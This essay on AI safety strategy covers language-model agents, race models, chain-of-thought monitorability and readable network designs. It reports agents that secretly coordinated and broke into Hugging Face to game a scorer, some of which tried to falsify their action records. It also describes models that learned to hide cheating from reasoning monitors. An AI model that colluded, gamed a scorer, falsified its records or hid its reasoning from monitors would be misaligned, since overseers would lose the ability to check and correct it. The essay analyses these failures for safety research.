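Christiano defended RLHF after the work had been done. In 2023 he applied similar reasoning to *language-model agents*, which barely worked yet. These systems pursue a task by having a language model plan, use tools and act in many steps. The best-known example was AutoGPT, a program that gave a language model a goal and ran it in a loop. Christiano thought such agents were an unusually safe route to powerful AI. He suspected that faster progress on them might do no net harm, even though it would draw more money into AI in general.

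Christiano's immediate purpose was narrower. He wanted ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, to publish more of its test results on what such agents could do. Some people who worried about AI risk feared that publishing the results would help developers build better agents.

### Why agents looked safer

Christiano contrasted these agents with systems that developers optimise *end to end*, adjusting the whole system to produce good final results regardless of how it reaches them. A network trained that way to run a business might make excellent decisions that nobody could explain. An agent like AutoGPT divides the job into tasks a person would recognise, such as finding a supplier or drafting an email, and passes the results along in ordinary language. People can read the intermediate steps and change any they dislike.

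He also expected less *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend. The agent picks each step by predicting what a person would do or approve of, so nobody has to reduce the goal to a number that the system could learn to game. In 2023 he thought agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

A good agent design also lets a weaker model do the work of a stronger one. Christiano thought complex models optimised end to end were more likely to conceal other aims while behaving well in training. He therefore preferred the world to rely more on agents and less on larger models at any given level of capability.

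If Christiano was right, agents were a safer paradigm that sacrificed very little competitiveness. They used existing models, and companies already wanted such agents, so they would easily stay within the tolerated gap. But the same commercial interest made outside help less valuable. Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents, though he tentatively guessed it was good, and he strongly discouraged anyone from accelerating them as a safety strategy. Capabilities researchers would find the improvements anyway. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that models do better when they write out their reasoning.

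He was more confident about publishing test results. He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about what AI systems can do are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, though he called the figure a wild guess. That argument can hold even if agents are no safer than other AI systems.

### One day now against half a day later

Christiano's accounting starts with an improvement that brings AI progress forward by one day now. Suppose that progress later slows by *r* days as a result, and that a day in that later period is worth *w* times as much for safety as a day now. The net effect, measured in present days, is

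*r* × *w* − 1.

The change breaks even when *r* × *w* = 1. Christiano guessed *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 2, which give a product of exactly 1. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and within that range the change could be either a net benefit or a net harm.

| Days regained later, *r* | Their worth at *w* = 2 | Net effect of one day's acceleration | Value of *w* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
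| 0.2 | 0.4 present days | loss of 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 present days | none | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 present days | gain of 0.8 | 1.1 |

An advance that brought progress forward by a month would therefore lose the equivalent of 18 present days at the low value of *r* and gain the equivalent of 24 at the high one. In both cases powerful AI arrives sooner. Any gain arises because more of the remaining time falls in the period when AI systems are already powerful.

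Christiano valued that period more because researchers could study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones, many more people would be working on the problem, and governments would have something concrete to react to. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. If *w* reached 8, an *r* of 0.125 would be enough to break even.

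This calculation leaves out any safety advantage of agents themselves. At Christiano's central guesses, the harm from acceleration (*c* in the trap's inequality) is zero, so even a slight safety advantage would justify the work. At *r* = 0.2, the advantage would have to be worth more than 0.6 of a day for each day of acceleration.

### Where the later slowdown is supposed to come from

The value of *r* is based on the idea of an overhang, or unused potential, which also figured in the dispute over RLHF. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agent design mattered a great deal, a modest sum could later produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities, perhaps when the underlying models were already strong enough to be dangerous. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements, leaving fewer to be made all at once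 later.

One objection is that progress compounds. Better agents bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and researchers, so a day gained now might turn into several. Christiano knew of this objection but thought the previous ten years were evidence against it. It has become stronger since, because AI agents now do some of the research that produces the next models. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace rather than slowed. If earlier agents brought that feedback forward, *r* could be negative. At *r* = −0.5 and *w* = 2, each day of acceleration loses the equivalent of two present days. The evidence is only suggestive, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have moved if agents had arrived later.

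Another objection is that people can use this reasoning to excuse almost any acceleration, which was also Ngo's complaint about the history of RLHF. Christiano's version limits this by requiring *r* to average zero across all kinds of progress, since powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner if every part of AI moved forward by one day. A positive value for one kind of progress therefore implies a negative value for another. Christiano guessed that software was above zero and computing hardware well below it, because neglected areas can expand quickly later and heavily funded ones cannot.

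That rules out the claim that the benefits of acceleration always outweigh its harms, but researchers can still persuade themselves that their own field is the neglected one. Spending on a field is a rough measure of how neglected it is. Agents were plausibly neglected in 2023, but they are now a main product of the leading companies, so the argument gives little support to accelerating them further.

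### Habryka's forecast

Habryka doubted that agents would stay as Christiano described them. He said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that he knew of almost no task on which splitting the work into separate pieces beat a well-written prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning in complicated game-like environments that demanded long-term planning. The results would still be language-model agents, but without the readable division of labour that was supposed to make them safe. He considered this among the worst directions AI could take for alignment.

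Christiano replied that models did much better when they wrote out their thinking, and that they had learned to do so almost entirely by copying people. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make only a marginal difference to performance, probably a smaller one than RLHF made. He also predicted that the advantage of written reasoning and tools over immediate answers would keep growing, and that even agents trained by reinforcement learning would still use steps that at least looked comprehensible.

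Another commenter asked why developers should not rely only on written reasoning and division of tasks, without reinforcement learning. Christiano answered that such a system would probably be uncompetitive. He preferred to let a model work through a problem in many readable steps, then train it to reach similar results more directly. In that training, an overseer would judge each proposed action on its merits, and the reward would not depend on the action's outcome. He thought this was about as safe as imitation and perhaps 30% less likely to fail because it was uncompetitive. If it was still not competitive enough, developers would have to start carefully rewarding outcomes. Each step towards competitiveness would thus bring the design closer to the kind of training it was meant to avoid.

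### What had happened by 2026

Habryka was right about the direction. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes how companies train the most advanced models. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning to reward a model for results, both on reasoning problems with checkable answers and on tasks that require acting in the outside world. They also use it to teach the model to behave in ways that raters approve of.

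Christiano's predictions about the form agents would take were more accurate. Agents still reason largely in text and act through ordinary software tools. But his guess that end-to-end training would add little looks wrong, since companies would be unlikely to run reinforcement learning at frontier scale for a marginal gain.

His hope about reward hacking fared worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass anyway.

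METR did not examine how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

Even if models keep reasoning readably, their reasoning protects people only if someone reads it in time and acts on it. In this case, the agents' readable reasoning helped mostly after the attack. Many wrote plainly that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found them uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct their motives. METR had more than a thousand transcripts to review, often millions of words or word fragments long, and had to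 hand most of the reading to other AI agents, whose mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. An OpenAI team had also seen some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that communication was.

None of this refutes Christiano's claim about the design he had in mind, because OpenAI had trained these agents in much the way Habryka feared. But people who advance a safer design cannot make others keep the feature that made it safe. Companies kept the tools and the long sequences of steps because they were useful, and added training on outcomes for the same reason. In the trap's inequality, that reduces the safety benefit *b* after the world has already borne the cost *c*.

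The aftermath somewhat supports the idea that later days are worth more. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. A company is unlikely to accept such delays before its systems have done something alarming.

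### What race models predict about a safer rival

Christiano's accounting has no separate term for how competitors respond, although premise 4 counts their responses among the sources of acceleration. Formal models of technology races address these responses directly. They are also relevant to what happens if a safer developer reaches the frontier with its design intact, a question the agents case leaves open.

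*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race, then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

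Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

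A safer competitor that nearly catches the leader therefore makes the leader more reckless. A competitor that pulls well ahead does better, because it can then take precautions without losing its lead. Low enmity also helps. At *e* = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety, so a competitor that others would be content to see win provokes much less recklessness.

An additional team usually raises the risk even if nobody knows who is ahead. In that version of the model, safety equals μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little, which would raise μ for every team.

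These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added chance to the race and found that if progress is even moderately uncertain, closely matched rivals do not keep cutting safety to outdo each other, because a slightly better chance of winning is not worth the risk of an accident. Public knowledge of each team's capabilities is the most dangerous arrangement only when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. The harm a safer entrant does by catching up with its rivals therefore depends on how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning, which nobody knows for AI.

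### When rivals copy the safer method

A safer developer may also share its methods or see rivals copy them. The model behind the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) uses a curve to show how much safety is available at each level of performance. A breakthrough in safety raises the curve, and companies then choose a new point on it. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, explains that companies may use the breakthrough to take more risk.

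In a hypothetical case, every company accepts a 10% chance of disaster. A new method would cut that to 5% if they kept building the same systems, but they build more powerful ones until the chance is back at 10%. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough in this way, and this is especially likely when the breakthrough is small.

The exception is a company already at its *performance boundary*, where further capability is prohibitively expensive. A safety breakthrough reduces risk there because the company can't trade the extra safety for performance. Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies already push performance as far as it will go. A safer paradigm loses some of this advantage if it also moves the boundary outwards. A safer competitor that gets rivals to adopt its method therefore succeeds only partly,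 unless something else limits how capable they make their systems.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) extends the problem to funding. In its model, a developer divides its spending between safety and performance, and safety can become more expensive as performance rises. The amount of safety that a given budget buys is proportional to *p*^−θ, where *p* is performance. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety that the same budget buys. Subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably make the race safer unless they differ a good deal from their competitors. A funder who keeps a slightly safer company at the frontier may be paying mostly for faster progress there.

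### Whether a shared danger slows the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies would not slow down even if a catastrophe would hurt all of them. In simplified form, a developer that deploys first gains a prize *V* and faces an expected loss *qD*, where *q* is the chance of catastrophe and *D* is the harm it would do. If a rival deploys first, the developer gets no prize but still faces *qD*. Deploying first is therefore better by *V*, however large *D* is. Tan concludes that even warning shots, meaning disasters short of the final one, will not stop the race, and proposes making developers liable for the harm or having the winner share the prize.

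The cancellation depends on the rival's system being just as dangerous. If a safer rival had a lower chance of catastrophe, *q*′, the gain from deploying first would be *V* − (*q* − *q*′)*D*, and a large enough *D* would make it worth letting the rival win. This may be the best theoretical argument for having a safer competitor at the frontier. The argument works only if others believe the competitor is safer, and that belief is hard to justify before anyone has run the design at scale. Models also differ on whether shared risk can deter racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk of a common disaster rules out perpetual racing.

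### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed 338 online participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round a participant chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. Games lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had advanced further won a large prize, but could still lose everything through a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

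The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Further analysis suggested that the participants were responding to each other. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among participants who had just seen both sides choose Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, participants further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

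A safer competitor at the frontier could therefore lead its rivals to imitate its caution, or they may cut corners because they have fallen behind. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger for AI companies, partly because the setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Its rules also imposed a large alignment tax, since a player who always chose Safe could never win outright and could tie only if the other player did the same. The experiment therefore did not test a safer design that is also faster.

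## Visible reasoning: a safety benefit that arrived with capability

Christiano's case for language-model agents depended on people being able to read the intermediate steps. Many of those steps now appear in the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Developers adopted it mainly because it let models solve harder problems, but overseers could also read it, so for a time the more capable design was also the easier one to oversee. That safety advantage has since shrunk, apparently in large part because the models kept improving.

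### Why writing helped both the model and its overseers

A language model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it must write something. If a problem needs more steps than that, an immediate answer will probably be wrong. But the model can write down an intermediate result, read it on the next pass, and continue from there, as a person uses paper for long division.

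*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) called visible reasoning a lucky accident for safety. On hard tasks, the architecture forces a model to write out its reasoning, which happens to be in ordinary language. Models were also bad at leaving information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

At first, people got models to reason this way by asking them to think step by step. OpenAI then trained models to do it, starting with o1-preview in 2024. Reinforcement learning rewarded good final answers, and the models learned which kinds of written reasoning led to them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company left the reasoning itself ungraded because a model rewarded only for the outcome has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1-preview's reasoning from users so that there would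 be no pressure to make it presentable. A secondary, commercial motive was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

Pachocki acknowledges that ungraded reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that a model has to think through in writing, but not misbehaviour it can carry out without written reasoning.

Tests at the end of 2025 were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some changed a detail of the task and checked whether a monitor, usually another AI model, could tell why the behaviour had changed. Others asked the monitor which of a problem's few valid solutions the model had followed, or whether the model had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to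 monitor. However, monitorability was very low on one test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear.

Spending more on reasoning therefore improved both performance and oversight. Like RLHF, it had a negative alignment tax.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind discuss *safer design patterns*, ways of building AI systems that make other safeguards more effective. They give readable reasoning as an example and recommend work on improving the performance of safe designs, which is a mild form of steering. They think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to existing training methods. Their recommendation accepts premise 3 of the trap, because a safe design that performs badly will not last.

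### What could take it away

In July 2025, Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity that might be fragile, and asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

One threat to visible reasoning comes from trying to make models behave better. If a monitor reads that a model plans to cheat on a coding task, the obvious response is to penalise such reasoning in training. OpenAI researchers tried this in *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed the intention in their reasoning. Shah and colleagues warn of the same effect.

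Developers cannot easily tell when they have passed that point. *CoT Monitoring* therefore suggests that they may have to give up strong training pressure on the reasoning altogether, along with any improvement it would have brought, a sacrifice it calls a *monitorability tax*. This sacrifice is hard to enforce because a small amount of this pressure does help at first.

Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it unintentionally graded the reasoning of several models during training, though it found no clear loss of monitorability. Agents now also mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, which is a harder problem to avoid. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and Pachocki says this blurs the boundary that OpenAI was trying to protect. Customers also want fast, cheap answers, and limiting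 the length of reasoning to provide them rewards a model for writing less.

### The price of a model that is easier to read

OpenAI later used "monitorability tax" for a different tradeoff, which it could study experimentally. Larger models do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning can happen inside the network, where a text monitor cannot detect it. A smaller model might reach the same answer by writing more.

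To test this, the team trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100, then gave each model reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems. They ran every model at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model writes before answering, and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well. They measured performance by the average pass rate on difficult science questions, a mathematics competition and programming contests.

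The measure of monitorability comes from the full paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*. It is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0. Random guessing scores 0.25 if it flags half of all cases.

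In general, a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The price was more computing power for each answer. A rough calculation shows why. The computation needed to write an answer is approximately proportional to the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the number of tokens *T*, so the cost of the small model relative to the large one is

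(*N*_small / *N*_large) × (*T*_small / *T*_large).

Suppose, for illustration, that the smaller model has a tenth of the parameters but has to write 30 times as much text. Each answer then takes three times as much computation. A one-time extra training cost can be spread over millions of customers, but the extra computation recurs with every answer.

A company can also accept the tax as lower performance. A company that has already decided to spend three times as much on each answer could let the large model reason for longer instead. OpenAI found that choosing the smaller model gave up a small amount of capability for considerably better monitorability. In Kokotajlo's terms, the company can choose to be less cost-competitive or less performance-competitive.

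The experiment has limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The performance tests resembled the training problems, so smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also left out waiting time, which could matter a great deal to chatbot users.

A company at the frontier faces a more basic limit. Switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer works when the large model is running at low effort, because the smaller one then has room to catch up. When the largest model is already reasoning at full length, there may be no smaller model that can match it. The switch is therefore easiest to make on routine work. On the hardest tasks, where a company would most want to monitor the system, it may mean a real loss of capability.

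OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, and reading the reasoning it produced in response, made its earlier behaviour easier to understand. This partial measure takes less computation, since a company could use it only for suspicious cases and leave most answers as they are.

### Better models need fewer written steps

OpenAI's 2025 results were somewhat reassuring about future training, since monitorability rose early in two large reinforcement-learning runs and then stayed about the same. The company was still reporting encouraging results in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot control what it writes while reasoning is unlikely to be good at hiding its intentions there.

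GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, weakened that reassurance. Researchers measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a review of OpenAI's safety documentation, that these figures understate the change because Astra can fit more thinking into the same number of tokens.

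Astra could also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested this with maths problems, estimating their difficulty by how long strong competition students would need to solve them. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Astra solved problems that take students about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. When UK AISI gave an earlier estimate for Astra in September, it cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

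In November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues investigated the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). One was ordinary progress in pretraining, which developers track with *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were later better at reasoning without writing. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also increase control over the reasoning.

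Neither ability directly measures monitorability, since a model that can conceal something may never do so. Wang and colleagues still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, calls on every frontier lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their ability to reason without writing out their steps.

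This is a harder problem than training pressure. A company loses fairly little by not grading a model's reasoning, but lowering perplexity is nearly the whole purpose of pretraining. If better prediction removes the need for written steps, a company that wants to preserve them must accept a weaker model or find a new way to encourage them.

People disagree about whether better prediction explains most of the decline. Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the drop is too large for intelligence alone to explain. OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but that control increased during Astra's training. He suspects that something else changed too. He hopes so, because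 a mistake in training would be easier to undo than a consequence of intelligence. The November study is consistent with both explanations, because it found effects from reinforcement learning and training data as well as from pretraining.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless someone intervened. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

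In tests, recent models evaded some kinds of monitor more often than earlier models. Monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but UK AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

Developers could also remove the need for written reasoning on purpose. A network represents information as *vectors*, long lists of numbers. Choosing a single token discards most of what a vector contains. If the model could pass the vector itself back through its layers, it could keep that information and reason for longer without writing. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or sometimes "neuralese".

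Early published results were mixed. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to replace its written reasoning steps with vectors. On school maths problems, the model was less accurate than with written reasoning (34.1% against 42.9%), but it produced about 8 tokens or vectors per problem instead of 25. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possible paths, it was more accurate (97.0% against 77.5%) and took about 14 steps instead of 49.

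A related design runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Geiping and colleagues built a version with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its performance on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, up to about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters would use. The repetitions make a small network act like a deeper one, but each repetition takes more computation.

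In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this second technique, known as *recurrent depth*, to improve Astra. Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had doubted that anyone could steer the next paradigm, wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety to date. He worried mainly that if companies kept adding repetitions, models might eventually do nearly all their reasoning where nobody could read it.

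Pachocki replied within hours that the reports had caused confusion. He said that the longest chain of sequential computation in OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline in monitorability had other causes. Several critics were relieved. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but feared a slippery slope towards many more. Details of Astra's design are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its performance comes from the technique or how much extending it would add.

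Those two quantities determine how strong the temptation is to abandon language and how hard it would be to return. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, pointed out that once groups of agents reason and communicate in vectors because it is more efficient, going back to language would be a huge cost for a company. A disadvantage that is small while everyone still uses words could become prohibitive after the industry has spent several years improving reasoning in vectors.

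### Has anyone agreed to pay?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might need to accept a monitorability tax as its models became more capable and were used in higher-stakes settings. Nine months later it released Astra to paying customers, although its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor. Customers had good reason to want the model, which scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

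OpenAI also considered Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. In a hypothetical case where monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Korbak says that monitors which see both reasoning and actions still work reliably, so such a large drop in detection is unlikely. But Mowshowitz is right that lower monitorability weakens any evidence of alignment that depends on reading the reasoning.

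OpenAI does make some sacrifices to keep its models observable. It tries to leave their reasoning ungraded, and it monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers at what it calls "significant compute cost". It has also said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said where that limit lies. No leading developer appears to have publicly promised to offer a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that is harder to read.

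Reporting on monitorability has advanced further than payment for it. OpenAI released many of its monitorability tests in April 2026 so that other developers could publish comparable results. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the joint paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. These filings let a regulator see a decline in monitorability, but they don't make an unmonitorable model more expensive to sell.

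Developers have selfish reasons to keep their models' reasoning readable. They run thousands of agents on their own computers, and METR could reconstruct the motives behind the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had written them down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same amount of misalignment is more dangerous in a more capable model. Mowshowitz thinks careless developers will eventually face the same limit, since few people will want a powerful system that is unreliable and impossible to check. But he notes that readable reasoning benefits the public as well as the company, so each company will by default sacrifice too much of it.

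A shared limit would address that. Korbak said he would love frontier labs to jointly commit to never training a frontier-scale model that reasons mostly in vectors, and Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to organise an industry standard. Pachocki worried that false reports about Astra would start a race, with competitors abandoning readable reasoning because they thought OpenAI already had. That risk is a good argument for outside inspection of architectures as well as voluntary promises, since a company can't easily prove its restraint while keeping its design secret.

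Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to organising the industry around chain of thought at all. He considers it too brittle as a basis for long-term safety, and thinks efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, particularly without a replacement. Shavit has the better argument for the next few years. Even temporary readability has helped investigators, and developers probably give up less by not extending recurrent depth now than they would later.

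The case offers less support for steering as a lasting solution. Readable reasoning met every condition that advocates of a safer paradigm could ask for. It was more capable than the alternative, leading companies adopted it voluntarily, and their researchers valued it for safety. In the trap's inequality, *p* was close to 1, but the benefit *b* began to shrink as progress made the written steps less necessary.

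Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, predicted that monitors that look inside the network would, within a year, be at least as good as reading the chain of thought. Greenblatt doubted that such methods would be ready so soon. He wrote that they might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring within a year, but only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value.

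## Networks built to be readable, and what that costs

Monitoring a network's internals would be easier if developers designed the network to be readable. Several teams have built such networks and compared them with ordinary models, so their experiments measure the shortfall of a safer paradigm more directly than the history of RLHF or agents can. The penalty has ranged from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing power. The designs with small penalties achieve them partly by leaving much of the network unreadable.

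### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A language model contains many simple units called *neurons*. Each takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by adjustable *weights*, and passes on a result, its *activation*. If every neuron stood for one idea, an engineer could see which ideas the model was using by checking which neurons were active. Some neurons do work like this, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one that responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars.

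The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if the features correspond to the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present, the two activations together identify it. But if you read only the first neuron, an activation of −0.5 could mean either of two features. Most features are rare, so they seldom occur together and interfere with each other, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to the interference.

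If this explanation is right, representing several features in one neuron helps the network perform well. Forcing each feature into its own neuron reduces the network's capacity, so making a network readable should impose an alignment tax.

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and interpret it afterwards. Julius Adebayo argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that this approach has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. He has a commercial interest in the question, since he runs Guide Labs, which builds readable models.

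### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, changed the function that each layer applies to its neurons' activations. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking most of the total. A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over four neurons shrinks, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The network therefore has a reason to give each important feature a neuron of its own.

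Used alone, SoLU made neurons much easier to read, but the model performed like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. The team then added a step that rescales each layer's activations to a standard size. This removed the penalty, and at every size up to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

To measure readability, the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted the neuron as readable if they could find, within a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

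The rescaling step has its own drawback because it amplifies the weak, spread-out patterns that SoLU had suppressed, which lets the network keep using them. One researcher checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After rescaling, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. Some of the hidden structure had apparently moved into small activations, so an engineer who looked only at the strong ones would miss it and might think the network was fully understood.

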